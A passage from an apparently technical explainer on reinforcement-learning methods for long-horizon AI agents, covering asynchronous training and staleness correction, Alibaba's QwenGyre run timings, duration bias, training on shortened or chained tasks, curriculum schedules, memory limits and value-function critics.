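| 1 | 1,024 | 50 hours | 12.5 days |
| 3 | 2,048 | 25 hours | 6.3 days |
| 7 | 4,096 | 12.5 hours | 3.1 days |

If the model learns as much from old episodes as from fresh ones, allowing staleness is a better use of extra machines than larger batches. With two-hour episodes and 2,048 agents running at once, batches of 2,048 episodes shortened the invented run to 2.6 days but used 128,000 agent-hours. A staleness of 3 would shorten it to about one day and still use only the original 51,200 agent-hours.

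Updates do not have to come at even intervals. R1-Zero's, for example, came in rounds of 16. Wang, Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for the average:

average staleness = extra batches + (updates per round − 1) ÷ 2

Alibaba gave all three designs the same average episode age, so that none gained speed by training on older episodes. The settings were the number of updates per round and the number of extra batches, which are batches the system starts before they are needed for the current round. Alternation used four updates and no extra batches, for an average age of (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 1.5 updates. QwenGyre used three updates and half an extra batch, and the permanent split used one update and one and a half extra batches, which both also give 1.5.

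Developers set quite different limits on how stale an episode may be. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reports that a staleness of 2 gave success rates comparable to those of training without staleness. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) accepts episodes from models up to eight versions old. A low limit can leave machines idle. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that with a limit of one update, machines still had to wait for the longest episodes at the end of each batch. Its developers therefore interrupt unfinished episodes when new weights arrive and let the updated model continue them. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a similar method, in which one long task can span several updates. Different parts of an episode may then come from different versions of the model.

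### Correcting for old episodes

An update should reflect what works for the current model, but old episodes show what an earlier model did. Suppose that at some point in a task the earlier model ran the tests first half the time, whereas the current model does so 80 percent of the time. The old episodes contain too few examples of the current model's usual behaviour. An importance weight corrects the proportions:

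weight = probability of the action under the current model ÷ probability under the model that chose it

An episode gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 if the agent ran the tests first, and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 if it didn't. Since each kind makes up half of the old episodes, their weighted shares are 0.8 and 0.2, the same shares they would have in fresh data.

The program would have to multiply the ratios of all the tokens in an episode to correct it exactly, so even small changes compound. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, the product is about 21,000 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), compared with about 0.00004 if each has become 1 percent less likely. A few episodes could therefore dominate the update and make it very noisy. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this problem and proposes a cap on the weights.

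A common alternative is to give each token its own weight. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlashREINFORCE* that this corrects for changes in how often the agent makes a choice in a given situation, but not for changes in how often it reaches that situation. For example, the earlier model might often have deleted a settings file and then spent 50 steps restoring it. If the current model rarely deletes the file, the deletion gets a low weight, but the 50 repair steps keep roughly their normal weights even though the current model hardly ever needs them.

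Hu and colleagues give an upper limit for the error that remains in the estimate of the current model's average reward:

error ≤ A × T² × κ

A is the largest possible advantage, T is the number of tokens, and κ measures how much the model's choices have changed per token. If the change per token stays the same, an episode ten times as long can have up to 100 times the error. This worst case is a poor guide to the typical error, but it explains why staleness that is harmless on short answers may be risky on long episodes.

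Clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can move, reduces the damage. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that drops a token if its probability ratio leaves the permitted range in either direction. In the paper's coding experiments, the range is 0.2 to 4. On mathematics tasks with a Python tool, ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, while GRPO with the stricter clipping remained stable. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent ten days reproducing the main finding. At two model sizes, training collapsed beyond a certain staleness without correction but remained stable with it.

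Dropping single tokens leaves the rest of an outdated episode in the update. Hu and colleagues instead discard the whole episode if the model's choices have changed too much on average. With this rule, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates at a staleness of about 4, and a 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 1,450 updates at a staleness of about 8.

### When the corrections fail

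Some failures appear only late in training. When Hu and colleagues dropped tokens instead of whole episodes, training collapsed near update 1,200. When they removed the rule for discarding episodes, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. Hou and colleagues report that dropping tokens worked well, but they trained for only about 1,000 updates, so they may have stopped before a collapse could appear. The two groups' training methods also differed in other ways.

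Limits can also be too strict. In earlier experiments, Hu and colleagues discarded episodes whose average token ratio was below 0.999 or above 1.001. This removed up to 99 percent of the data, and training collapsed.

Staleness may also force the developer to make smaller updates. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) varied the number of updates between deliveries of new weights to the acting machines and found that the largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number. A run already at this limit would have to halve its learning rate to double the number of updates between deliveries. It may then make twice as many updates per day, each about half as large, and gain little. A run well below the limit can keep more of the time saved. These experiments used ordinary GRPO on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so better corrections may move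 the limit.

Groups make staleness worse because finished episodes grow older while they wait for the slowest attempt. Hou et al. and Hu et al. therefore run each task only once and use the episode as soon as it ends. They then need another way to judge whether a reward is high for its task. Hou et al. train a second model to predict the reward. They report 29.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, against 27.0 percent for groups with the same clipping. The developers of the 750-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 used this method in its training. Hu et al. instead subtract the average reward of the whole batch. This needs no second model, but a success on an easy task counts as much as one on a hard task. In a controlled comparison on mathematics, their method came within 0.5 points of groups of four.

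### Alibaba's multi-hour runs

Alibaba's September 2026 report on QwenGyre describes a main experiment with 48 updates. Each update uses 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, or 512 episodes, so the whole run has 24,576 episodes. At 1.93 hours each, they take about 47,000 agent-hours, or more than five years for one agent working alone. The run is nearly the same size as the hypothetical one with two-hour episodes.

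QwenGyre completed the first 12 updates in 16.1 hours, or one every 80 minutes, which is less time than an average episode takes. If each update had waited for its own batch, the 12 updates would have taken at least 35 hours, because an average batch takes at least as long as one task, which takes 2.96 hours. Over all 48 updates, QwenGyre was 1.42 to 1.53 times as fast as a permanent split and 1.36 to 1.47 times as fast as alternation. Scores during training were similar under all three designs.

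The researchers also trained Qwen 3.8, Alibaba's flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on 192 servers:

| Design | Hours for 48 updates | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|
| QwenGyre | 75.4 | 1.6 |
| All servers alternate | 91.5 | 1.9 |
| Permanent split | 134.6 | 2.8 |

Each design had the same number of servers, so QwenGyre saved machine time in the same proportion as clock time. Its gain over alternation was smaller than with the 122-billion-parameter model. For 61 percent of tasks with complete records, the slowest of the 16 attempts took at least four hours, and many attempts ended close to the time limit. When most groups finish at about the same time, few servers become free early. The permanent split did worst because servers reserved for training could not run agents during the long wait.

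Over the 48 updates, the model's score on NL2RepoBench, a benchmark of the same kind of task, rose from 52.5 to 58.5 percent.

### Scoring work that ran out of time

Long tasks need time limits, so the developer has to decide how to score episodes that run out of time. If they all earned zero, a nearly complete project would score the same as no work at all. Discarding them would instead train the model mainly on attempts that ended quickly.

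QwenGyre keeps the agent's files when time runs out and scores them by the same rules as finished work. If the score is the share of tests passed, an unfinished project that passes 40 percent of the tests earns 0.4. In the runs with the smaller model, the agent ran out of time in 6.25 percent of episodes (about 1,500), and the training program used the scores from those episodes.

When the verifier fails, the missing score does not mean that the work was bad, so the system can repeat the check on the same files until the episode's overall time budget runs out. If there is still no valid score, the system excludes the episode from training. It excluded 0.87 percent of episodes, or about 200, for this reason. In rare cases an episode fails before there is anything to assess, for instance because the virtual computer doesn't start, and the system enters a zero as a placeholder.

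A long episode can also split into several separate lines of text, because the main agent may hand parts of the work to other agents and replaces its own history with a summary when the history becomes too long. One recorded episode contained 636 requests to the model and ten lines of text, some with the same beginning. Training on all of them would take a lot of compute and count the shared beginnings several times. QwenGyre picks at most five lines per episode, giving priority to the main agent, and counts shared parts once. This gave similar training scores to using every line and cut the main computation for updates by 25 percent. Using only one line of the main agent's work gave lower scores.

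### What Alibaba's results leave open

Alibaba's researchers measured the timings and scores of their own system, QwenGyre, and also set up the two designs they compared it with. They tested all three designs at the same average staleness and did not include a run on fresh episodes only, so their results show how much time the scheduling saves but not how much the staleness reduces learning. Forty-eight updates are also far too few to reveal the kind of failure that Hu and colleagues saw after 1,200 or 4,000. The researchers say they have not tested much smaller groups of machines or isolated how the order in which the system uses finished tasks affects learning.

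The paper's limit of 384 episodes at once for the 2.4-trillion-parameter run is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Over 75.4 hours, that limit allows at most about 29,000 agent-hours, so the total of 47,000 agent-hours applies only to the smaller model. If the larger run also used 24,576 episodes, they averaged at most about 1.2 hours, which seems short for tasks whose slowest attempts mostly took four hours or more.

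Other recent reports confirm that developers now train agents for work of this length, or at very large scale. *Marathoner* (2026) describes an agent that can work for several hours and make hundreds of tool calls. Its results on two benchmarks improved as the developers increased the number of training tasks from 1,000 to 8,000. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve training jobs with more than 80 million episodes in total. They used up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for running the model, or about 4.5 chips running the model for each chip training it. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers raised the time limit on episodes as training went on but did not systematically measure how this affected efficiency.

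### Why fast actions can win

Training on results as they arrive can also change what the agent learns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model to write programs for Kaggle contests. In one contest, the agent had to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. During training, its programs became faster until nearly all of them used logistic regression, a simple statistical method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64. A slower method, the random forest, scored 0.65.

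The researchers explain this with a simplified calculation. Let π be the probability that the agent chooses an action, t the time the action takes, and T the length of the training period. The number of completed examples is then approximately

completed examples = π × T ÷ t

The action's total influence on the update is this number multiplied by its average advantage. Suppose the agent chooses between a one-minute program and a ten-minute program with equal probability. In 1,000 minutes, the formula gives 500 examples of the fast program and 50 of the slow one. If the fast program has an average advantage of 0.1 and the slow one 0.5, the fast program's total influence is 500 × 0.1 = 50 and the slow one's is 50 × 0.5 = 25. The update favours the fast program, even though the slow one's average advantage is five times as large.

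To correct this, Yang and colleagues multiply each example's contribution by the time the action took:

influence = (π × T ÷ t) × t × advantage = π × T × advantage

The time cancels out. In the example, the fast program's influence stays at 50 and the slow program's rises to 250, in line with their advantages. In practice, the researchers divide each time by the average time in the batch, which keeps updates from becoming too large.

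The 2026 conference version of the paper adds a proof that treats the duration as an importance weight. If an action's share of the results is proportional to its true probability divided by its duration, multiplying by the duration restores the right proportions, so the average update points in the same direction as it would without the bias.

That condition does not hold in every asynchronous run. Suppose a machine repeatedly picks one of the two programs at random and runs it to completion. In 1,100 minutes it completes each program about 100 times. The results are already in the right proportions, so weighting them by duration would give the slow program too much influence. The bias arises if the run cuts off slow actions or stops waiting for them. Yang and colleagues' program does stop waiting, since it updates the model as soon as 128 attempts have finished. Even then, weighting cannot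 recover what the model would have learned from attempts that never reached the training program.

The researchers tested their methods on 12 Kaggle contests with a 3-billion-parameter model. They trained a separate copy for each contest, which took one to three days on eight chips, and compared the best of 128 final programs. Duration weighting alone improved the best result by an average of 3.85 percent. With it, the agent also found slower but better methods such as gradient boosting, although its programs still became faster during training. Partial credit for steps such as loading the data brought a gain of 22 percent.

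With all the methods combined, the trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in eight of the eleven contests in which Claude produced a valid result. This comparison is better evidence for training on each contest separately than for duration weighting. The researchers had also chosen contests in which the small model could already produce a valid answer.

### Keeping slow episodes in the data

Larger training runs have the same problem with whole episodes. Training for *T1* (2026), a command-line agent, starts more attempts than it needs, uses the first full batch to finish and cancels the rest. In one update, this removed 48 of 561 attempts. The batch was still full, so counting completed episodes did not reveal the loss. Harder tasks often take longer, so cancelling the slowest attempts removes partial successes that the agent could have learned from.

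If a run keeps every episode, the bias is mainly a problem at the start, when only short episodes have had time to finish. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that these can dominate the first batches. DeepSeek can discard some of them, and it limits how many episodes from each set of tasks run at once. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers collect several batches' worth of episodes before the first update. They then sort the episodes by length and take one from each length range, so every batch contains short and long ones.

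Limits on staleness can bring the bias back later in training. Long episodes are more likely to exceed the limit before they end, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that rejecting the oldest episodes may therefore remove more of the hard problems. It distinguishes updates that happen while the agent is working from those that happen while a finished episode waits to be used in training. Developers can reduce this wait without discarding slow work. VenusRL also gives a running episode that is about to become too old priority over all newer ones until it finishes.

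## Training on shorter versions of long tasks

Asynchronous training keeps machines busy during long episodes, but each episode still takes hours. Developers can save more time by training the agent on shorter tasks. They can stop attempts early, shrink the environment so that each action finishes sooner, or join short problems into chains of any length. The savings are worthwhile only if the agent can apply what it learns to full-length tasks.

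### Stopping attempts early

Liu and colleagues trained KLong, an agent with 106 billion parameters, mainly to replicate research papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long for reinforcement learning, so they stopped episodes after two hours in the first stage of training, four in the second and six in the third. A judge model then graded whatever code the agent had written.

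Training on shorter episodes can save a lot of calendar time. The invented run takes 25 days with 12-hour episodes. It would take seven and a half days if the first 20 updates used two-hour episodes, the next 20 used four-hour episodes and the last 10 used six-hour episodes.

Early stopping suits paper replication because a rubric can give credit for unfinished work. A search agent that has to give one final answer may have nothing to grade at the cutoff. *LexiHorizon* (2026) points out that an agent gets no feedback on the result if it reaches its text limit before answering. That system allows its search agents more text per episode and keeps only recent tool results in full.

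Even KLong's shortened episodes were too long for the model to read at once, so Liu and colleagues split them into overlapping pieces. Each piece contains the instructions and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by one stretch of the later work. The training program compares the reward for each piece with the average reward across all pieces from attempts at the same paper. However, a piece from the sixth hour may omit a decision from the third hour that explains what the agent is doing.

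The fixed cutoff also created a new bottleneck. Most episodes started and ended together, so the grading requests reached the judge all at once, and the machines that ran the agents sat idle until the grading was done. The researchers used the idle machines to start episodes for the next round, and these continued after the grading ended.

### How much reinforcement learning added to KLong

Liu and colleagues tested the model on PaperBench after each stage of training:

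| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| General training, including some agent tasks | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long replications | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation training, before any reinforcement learning, produced 17.3 points (72 percent) of the 24-point improvement. The researchers collected thousands of replications by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, kept the good ones and split them into pieces in the same way. After training on these, the model worked for 8.9 hours per paper instead of 1.5, and took 733 turns instead of 115. Claude scored 69.8 on the same test, so the model had a better agent to imitate, which a developer who already has the strongest available model would lack.

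Reinforcement learning added 6.7 points. Scores rose on 14 of the 20 papers and fell on 6, and they varied widely from stage to stage. One paper scored 31 after imitation, then 61, 31 and finally 64 at the six-hour limit. If we treat the 20 papers as a random sample, the standard error of the 6.7-point gain is about 3.1 points. Reinforcement learning probably helped, but the gains of 1.4 points at each of the first two limits could easily be due to chance.

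The researchers report no run that used a six-hour limit throughout, so the results also do not show that raising the limit in stages was better. If each stage continued from the previous one, as their description implies, the six-hour model had also trained for longer than the models from earlier stages. They used the reduced version of PaperBench, which grades only the source code.

### Raising a limit on actions

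Other projects limit the number of actions instead of the clock time, partly because extra actions are of little use to an agent that does not yet know what to do. In preliminary experiments for *AgentGym-RL* (2025), agents that could take many turns from the start often fell into repetitive reasoning and unproductive actions, and training eventually collapsed. *AgentGym-RL* therefore starts with a low limit and raises it at set intervals.

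*Long-MDR* (2026) describes a similar problem with agents that research questions using text and images. A run that allowed 75 rounds of tool use from the start did no better in early tests than a warm-up run limited to 25, and then got worse.

A rising limit can also reduce how much training an agent needs. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports that web agents trained this way on about 700 tasks did nearly 3 percent better than agents with a fixed limit of 20 steps, and needed 40 percent fewer training steps. Multiplying the limit worked better than adding to it.

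A schedule that only raises the limit will eventually use compute on steps that no longer help. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) adjust the limit based on the length within which 90 percent of successful episodes finish. If 90 of 100 successful episodes take 18 steps or fewer, that length is 18 steps. On AppWorld and on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use, this method had the highest success rates of those compared and used up to 25 percent fewer tokens per update.

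### Shrinking the environment

Zhou and colleagues at Meta kept the number of actions the same but made each one faster. Most of the execution time in machine-learning contests goes into processing data, so their system, SandMLE, generates new contests with only 50 to 200 examples. The 60 source contests came from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle contests, and had an average of about 4 million examples each.

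They could not simply take a small sample of each original dataset. A different test set would make the scores on the original leaderboard meaningless, and sampling would not produce any new tasks. SandMLE therefore uses several language-model agents to build each contest from scratch. In one example, the starting point was a contest to identify animal species in photographs:

1. The first agent reduces the contest to its structure, 23 categories of very unequal size, and chooses a new subject, damage to city roads photographed from moving vehicles.
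2. The second agent writes a program that draws 147 artificial road images with motion blur and assigns the correct labels by a hidden rule, based on features such as edges and contrast. It also trains simple models on the images to set the scores required for each medal.
3. The third agent writes the scoring program.
4. The fourth agent writes the instructions that the contestant will see.

Automatic checks then discard tasks whose programs fail or whose medal thresholds are in the wrong order. Of 1,200 tasks, 912 passed, and the researchers used 848 of them for training.

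The average execution time fell from 196 seconds to 14, which shortens an episode of 20 executions from 65 minutes to less than 5. Zhou and colleagues trained for 100 updates, which would require 109 hours of waiting for code to run at the original speed and 8 hours at the new one, not counting the time the model needs to write.

### Credit for partial results

A weak model almost never wins a gold medal, even in a small contest. Zhou and colleagues therefore divided the reward into parts that add up to 1:

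| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Using the required format for reasoning | up to 0.1 |
| Producing a valid set of predictions | 0.3 |
| Beating the median score | 0.1 |
| Reaching the bronze threshold | 0.2 |
| Reaching the silver threshold | 0.2 |
| Reaching the gold threshold | 0.1 |

An agent that follows the format and reaches bronze but not silver earns 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. Every component except the format score depends on the final predictions, so this is a graded outcome reward.

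For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with a reward of 0.1 for format and 0.9 for gold. The largest of these, with 30 billion parameters, won medals in 3 of the 22 test contests and produced valid predictions in 86 percent of them. The copy trained on the divided reward won medals in 6 contests and produced valid predictions in all 22.

### Results on full-size contests

The 22 contests in MLE-bench-lite, the easier part of MLE-bench, use their original datasets. The table shows how many of these contests each model won a medal in. The imitation stage used Claude's attempts at the 60 source contests.

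| Model size | No extra training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 30 billion | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Models of all three sizes improved, but the differences are small. The largest gain over imitation that Zhou and colleagues report is 66.9 percent, which corresponds to two more medals.

The gains also depended on the agent program, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. With a program called AIRA, training raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 2 medals to 5 and the 30-billion-parameter model from 4 to 6. With another program, AIDE, the smaller model rose from 6 to 7 and the larger stayed at 3.

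MLE-Dojo provides a broader test with 62 additional contests. Its main score is approximately the percentage of leaderboard entries that the agent beats.

| Model and agent program | No extra training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, MLE-Agent | 9.6 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| 14 billion, AIDE | 37.7 | 27.5 | 37.9 |
| 30 billion, MLE-Agent | 29.1 | 7.3 | 38.6 |
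| 30 billion, AIDE | 26.0 | 28.1 | 28.7 |

Reinforcement learning on tiny datasets improved all four results, one of them only slightly. Training by imitation lowered three of them, apparently because the model learned habits that suited only the program used for the demonstrations.

The short tasks leave out some decisions that matter in real contests. During training, each execution could last at most 90 seconds, compared with four hours in the MLE-bench tests. The training program ignored episodes that exceeded the limit, so the agent never learned whether a slow method was worth the extra time. The best method for 150 examples may also be a poor choice for 4 million, since large neural networks usually need a lot of data.

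### Joining short problems into chains

A developer can also build long tasks from short ones. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) chains school mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. In the paper's example, Weng earns $12 an hour, so she gets $10 for 50 minutes of work. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, and her relatives give her $45, so she still needs $5. James then writes a letter with that many pages to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model receives a reward only if the final number is right.

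The chains turned out to be harder than their parts suggest. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 82.8 percent of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5 percent of two-problem chains (0.828²) and 56.8 percent of three-problem chains (0.828³). It actually solved 35.1 and 20.1 percent. The researchers describe the difference with a second kind of reliability:

success up to step j = p × σⱼ × success up to step j − 1

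Here p is the model's reliability on a single problem, and σⱼ is its reliability at the extra work that step j requires, such as keeping track of earlier answers. For two-problem chains, reliability at the extra work works out to 0.351 ÷ (0.828 × 0.828) ≈ 0.51, so the model fails at it about half the time. Some of these failures may simply be due to harder arithmetic, since inserting an earlier answer changes the numbers in the next problem and can make them harder to work with.

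The researchers trained the model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each length. They compared it with models that received the same amount of computation but a different selection of chains:

| Training | One problem | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
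| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| One to five, in order | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems made the model better at single problems but hardly helped with chains. Training only on the longest chains did not help with those chains either, because the model rarely solved one and so rarely received a reward.

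Long examples are often scarce, but developers can partly make up for this with more computation. In another experiment, with chains of up to four problems, Motwani and colleagues halved the number of four-problem examples from 100 to 50 and added shorter ones. The model was almost as accurate on four-problem chains (16.1 percent instead of 16.6) but needed 24 percent more training tokens.

### What the proof says about sample numbers

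Motwani and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of such chains, that training in stages can require far fewer episodes. In this model, the reliability of an update depends on the number of successful episodes in the batch:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ number of episodes × success rate

Suppose an agent initially gets each step right half the time. It completes a 10-step task once in about 1,000 attempts and a 20-step task once in about a million. If it trains directly on the full task, the batch must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

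Suppose that training adds one step at a time, and that the agent can already complete all earlier steps in at least half its attempts. If it gets the new step right half the time, it succeeds in at least a quarter of attempts, whether the new step is the tenth or the twentieth. The batch still has to grow in proportion to the number of steps, because longer tasks require more reliable steps. To complete half its attempts, the agent must get each step right 93 percent of the time in a 10-step task and 97 percent in a 20-step task. Failures at the new step then become rare, so the agent needs more episodes to learn from them.

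The proof assumes that each position in the chain needs its own skill, which practice on shorter chains cannot improve, and that the agent doesn't forget earlier skills. It counts episodes regardless of how long they take. If the new steps come at the end of a 12-hour task, the last stage of training still needs 12-hour episodes.

The theory predicts that training on a mixture of all lengths should work but take longer than training in stages, by a factor of about the number of lengths, which was five in this experiment. Instead, the mixture made the model much worse on two-problem chains than before training. The theory does not explain this decline, so some of the advantage of training in stages may come from settings that did not suit the mixture.

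### From short practice to long tasks

The chains are the cleanest test of transfer because the researchers control their length exactly. After training on chains of up to five problems, the model solved 3.5 percent of six-problem chains and 2.2 percent of eight-problem chains, up from none before. Even these few successes give the next stage of training something to reward.

The model may do better on longer chains mostly because it improved at the steps it had practised. Dividing accuracy on four-problem chains by accuracy on three-problem chains gives roughly the chance that the model solves the fourth problem after solving the first three. Training on chains of up to three problems raised this chance from 33 to 41 percent. The same calculation for the fifth problem gives 53 percent before training and 51 percent after training on chains of up to four. After training, the model reached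 the first unpractised problem more often but was not consistently better at solving it.

Some of the skill also carried over to other tasks. On AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 5.1 to 10.5 percent, compared with 6.9 percent after ordinary training on single problems. Its score rose from 22.9 to 47.1 percent on logic puzzles but fell from 3.7 to 2.6 percent on geometry. All of these tasks are written exercises, with no environment for the model to change.

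SandMLE is better evidence for agents, since its models had to handle real datasets and much slower code in the tests. The larger gains on MLE-Dojo suggest that the models learned useful skills for running experiments, such as reading errors and revising a program. But the contests in both benchmarks resemble the source contests, so the results don't indicate how well small environments would work for other kinds of tasks.

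KLong's evidence for transfer to longer work is weaker. The tests allowed 12 hours and training at most 6, but the model had already learned to work for almost 9 hours from Claude's attempts. In Liu and colleagues' tests on other benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the number of solved tasks from 304 to 314 of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, from 7 to 8 of 48 on a set of hard command-line tasks, and from 15 to 23 of 300 on a security benchmark. These gains are small, and they are examples of transfer from longer tasks to shorter ones, since software and command-line tasks take roughly a tenth as long as replicating a paper.

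Neither KLong nor SandMLE trained a comparable model on full-length episodes, so we cannot tell how much performance they gave up to save time.

### Recovering from early mistakes

Some mistakes have no visible effect for hours. An agent replicating a paper might prepare the data incorrectly in the first hour and find out only when an experiment gives an implausible result in the seventh. If every training episode ends by the sixth hour, the agent may earn a good score for the faulty work and never practise repairing it. KLong's cutoff is likely to remove this kind of experience in particular, because in one replication that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent took most of its turns early, while reading and programming, and spent the later hours mainly running experiments.

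However, long episodes do not guarantee useful practice in recovering from mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A long episode may therefore consist mostly of one repeated mistake.

Training on longer examples can also make an agent too persistent. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained on examples of different lengths. Those trained at the shortest length gave up too soon. Those trained at the longest were best at recovering when a task required it, but did worse on some tasks that agents trained on shorter examples could already solve. On a task with the text editor Vim, an agent trained at half the maximum length succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while the agent trained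 at the full length succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23. In another task, the agent trained at the full length often wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained models' advantage over the originals grew as agents were allowed more turns. Under tight limits, the original model did better on some tasks, even though those tasks were still solvable within the limit. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly improves abilities that need many turns to be useful, rather than making every single action better. If they are right, short training episodes may leave out much of what reinforcement learning is good at teaching.

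A developer can train an agent on the later parts of a task without running all of it by starting episodes in the middle. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) starts training near the end of successful attempts and gradually moves the starting point towards the beginning. The method needs existing successful attempts, which may contain few of the mistakes the agent would make, so it later adds starting points that the agent has reached on its own. For tasks with experiments that run for hours, the developer would also have to save the files and running programs at each starting point.

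### Managing memory

Longer tasks also produce more text than a model can read at once. Zhou and colleagues trained SandMLE's agents with a limit of 20 turns, then tested the 30-billion-parameter model with different limits. Its results improved as the limit rose to 30 turns, so what it had learned remained useful somewhat beyond the training length. At higher limits, its results got worse. The agent program deleted old messages about failed code to make room, and without a record of what it had tried, the model often repeated itself.

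This failure depends on the amount of text, not directly on the hours. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can read at once and the information a system keeps between steps can vary independently. A developer could therefore make memory matter in a short episode by giving the agent less room for text, so that it has to summarise its work after 10 turns instead of 100. The agent would practise deciding what to keep, but it would soon find out whether it needed a detail it dropped. In a 12-hour task, that detail may not matter until the next experiment finishes hours later.

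## Giving rewards before the episode ends

A developer can keep the full episode and try to learn more from it instead of shortening the task. An outcome reward gives all steps the same credit, but step rewards can separate good steps from bad ones. Most of the methods below reduce the number of episodes a run needs, but only a few shorten the wait for an episode to finish.

### Predicting the final result

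A value function, or "critic", is a network that reads an unfinished episode and predicts its final reward. If the prediction rises after a step, the step probably helped. The temporal-difference error measures this change:

error = reward for the step + γ × prediction after the step − prediction before it

Suppose for now that the discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards, is 1. An agent is repairing a program, and the critic predicts a 0.4 probability of success. The agent finds the faulty line, and the prediction rises to 0.7, an error of +0.3. It then deletes a file it needs, and the prediction falls to 0.2, an error of −0.5. When the attempt fails, the final error is −0.2. The three errors spread the result over the steps and add up to −0.4, which is the final reward of 0 minus the first prediction.

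If the predictions are wrong, so is the credit. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine each step's error with later ones:

advantage = this error + γλ × next error + (γλ)² × the one after that + …

With λ = 0, the sum includes only the immediate change in the prediction, which keeps noise low but lets the critic's mistakes bias the estimate. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the sum is the actual result minus the prediction at that step, which is correct on average but noisy. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because no amount of data removes it.

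The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 0.95 a common starting value for λ. In a long episode, this value makes training rely heavily on the critic, since an error 100 steps later gets only 0.6 percent (0.95¹⁰⁰) of the weight of an error at the current step. Developers can move λ closer to 1 as episodes get longer. They can also have the critic make one prediction per turn instead of one per token, as in *Turn-PPO* (2025). An episode of 100 turns with 500 tokens each then has 100 errors to combine instead of 50,000.

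### When a critic pays for itself

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared critics with group-relative advantages in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They describe the quality of an update by how closely it points in the right direction, where 1 is perfect:

expected accuracy ≈ c ÷ √(1 + noise scale ÷ B)

B is the number of episodes per update, and c is the accuracy that an unlimited number of episodes would give. A critic usually lowers the noise scale, but its mistakes also lower c. The values in this example are invented:

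| Episodes per update | Critic (c = 0.8, noise scale 100) | Group comparison (c = 1, noise scale 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A critic is more useful in longer episodes because they are noisier. In a simple pendulum-balancing task with 5-step episodes, group comparison needed 4 episodes per update to overtake a method that relied heavily on its critic. It needed 256 with 25-step episodes and 65,536 with 200-step episodes.

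The researchers also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks for 200 updates. The version trained with a critic and 128 episodes per update matched the version trained with group comparison and 512 episodes, at an estimated 91 chip-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 episodes, both methods scored about the same, but group comparison used 18 to 29 percent less computation. These results come from one training run per setting.

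The smaller run used 25,600 episodes and the larger one 102,400. The critic also had 250 preliminary updates of 64 episodes each, or 16,000 episodes if none were reused. Even counting these, the smaller run would save about 120,000 agent-hours if each episode took two hours. It would not finish sooner, since both runs made 200 updates. The critic could also see the hidden tests and the target state of the computer, which are not available in many real tasks.

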